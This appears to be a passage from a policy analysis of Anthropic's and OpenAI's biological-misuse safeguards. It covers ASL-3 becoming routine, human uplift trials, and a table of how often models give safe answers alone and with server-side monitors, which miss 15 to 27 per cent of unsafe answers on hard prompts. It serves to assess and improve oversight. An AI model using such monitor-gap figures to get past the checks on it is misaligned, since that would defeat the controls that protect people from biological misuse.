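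In its February report, Anthropic distinguished between the risk its own models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if all developers had similar models and practices. It judged both to be very low at the time. Neither assessment covers the actual risk from the whole industry, in which some developers have weaker safeguards and others publish their models' weights.

The safeguards could still be worth having. They make it harder to misuse the most capable models, which might help with steps that weaker ones get wrong. If open models take a year to match a hosted one, the safeguards also give governments and laboratories a year to improve their defences against biological attacks. But Anthropic and OpenAI cannot extend that period by improving their own classifiers, because it depends on how soon other developers release open models that match theirs.

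### From exception to routine

Within nine months of introducing ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had made them standard for its large models. By February 2026 they also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now required them for any model whose general capabilities, as measured by automated tests, matched or exceeded those of Opus 4.

This changed the purpose of the expensive human trials. In 2025 Anthropic had used one to help decide whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. It now reserved them for models below the frontier, which might be weak enough not to need safeguards. As a result, the best evidence on how much the safeguarded models could help a novice was still the Opus 4 trial from May 2025, even though the score on the second long virology task had risen from 0.72 for Opus 4 to 0.912 for Opus 4.6.

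Anthropic had said that it might return Opus 4 to the lower safeguard level if further testing cleared it. In February 2026 it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. Because the company applied the safeguards routinely, it did not have to settle that question for each new model, and cheaper classifiers made this easier.

OpenAI also extended the High treatment to its fast models with GPT-5.5 Instant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cites the model's test scores to explain the similar decision on cybersecurity, but it doesn't link the biology decision to any score. The High label had become a poor guide to what OpenAI had found in testing. In biology, the model beat the typical expert on virology questions but scored below the expert mark on both open-ended tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

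The same document has something that the 2025 system cards lacked, which is a test of the model and its monitors on the same material. OpenAI wrote these prompts to be especially difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. The last column follows from the other two:

| Model | Safe answers from the model alone | Safe answers with monitors | Share of unsafe answers the monitors stopped |
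|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.4% | 97.4% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 81.3% | 94.9% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 48.1% | 92.3% | 85% |

The monitors stopped between 73 and 85 per cent of the unsafe answers. That is close to the 80 per cent implied by OpenAI's separate figures for ChatGPT agent's two monitors, which makes the earlier estimate more believable. The other 15 to 27 per cent got through, before counting any bans.

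The first column, which covers difficult prompts, matters more for hosting. On these prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant alone failed to give safe answers more than half the time. OpenAI noticed the decline, tested the model again with the monitors on, and released it. Nearly half of the safe answers on these prompts depended on the monitors, which run beside the model on OpenAI's servers and would not be included in a stolen copy. Most people would never notice the weakness, because the model alone gave safe answers 98.9 per cent of the time on prompts taken from real use.
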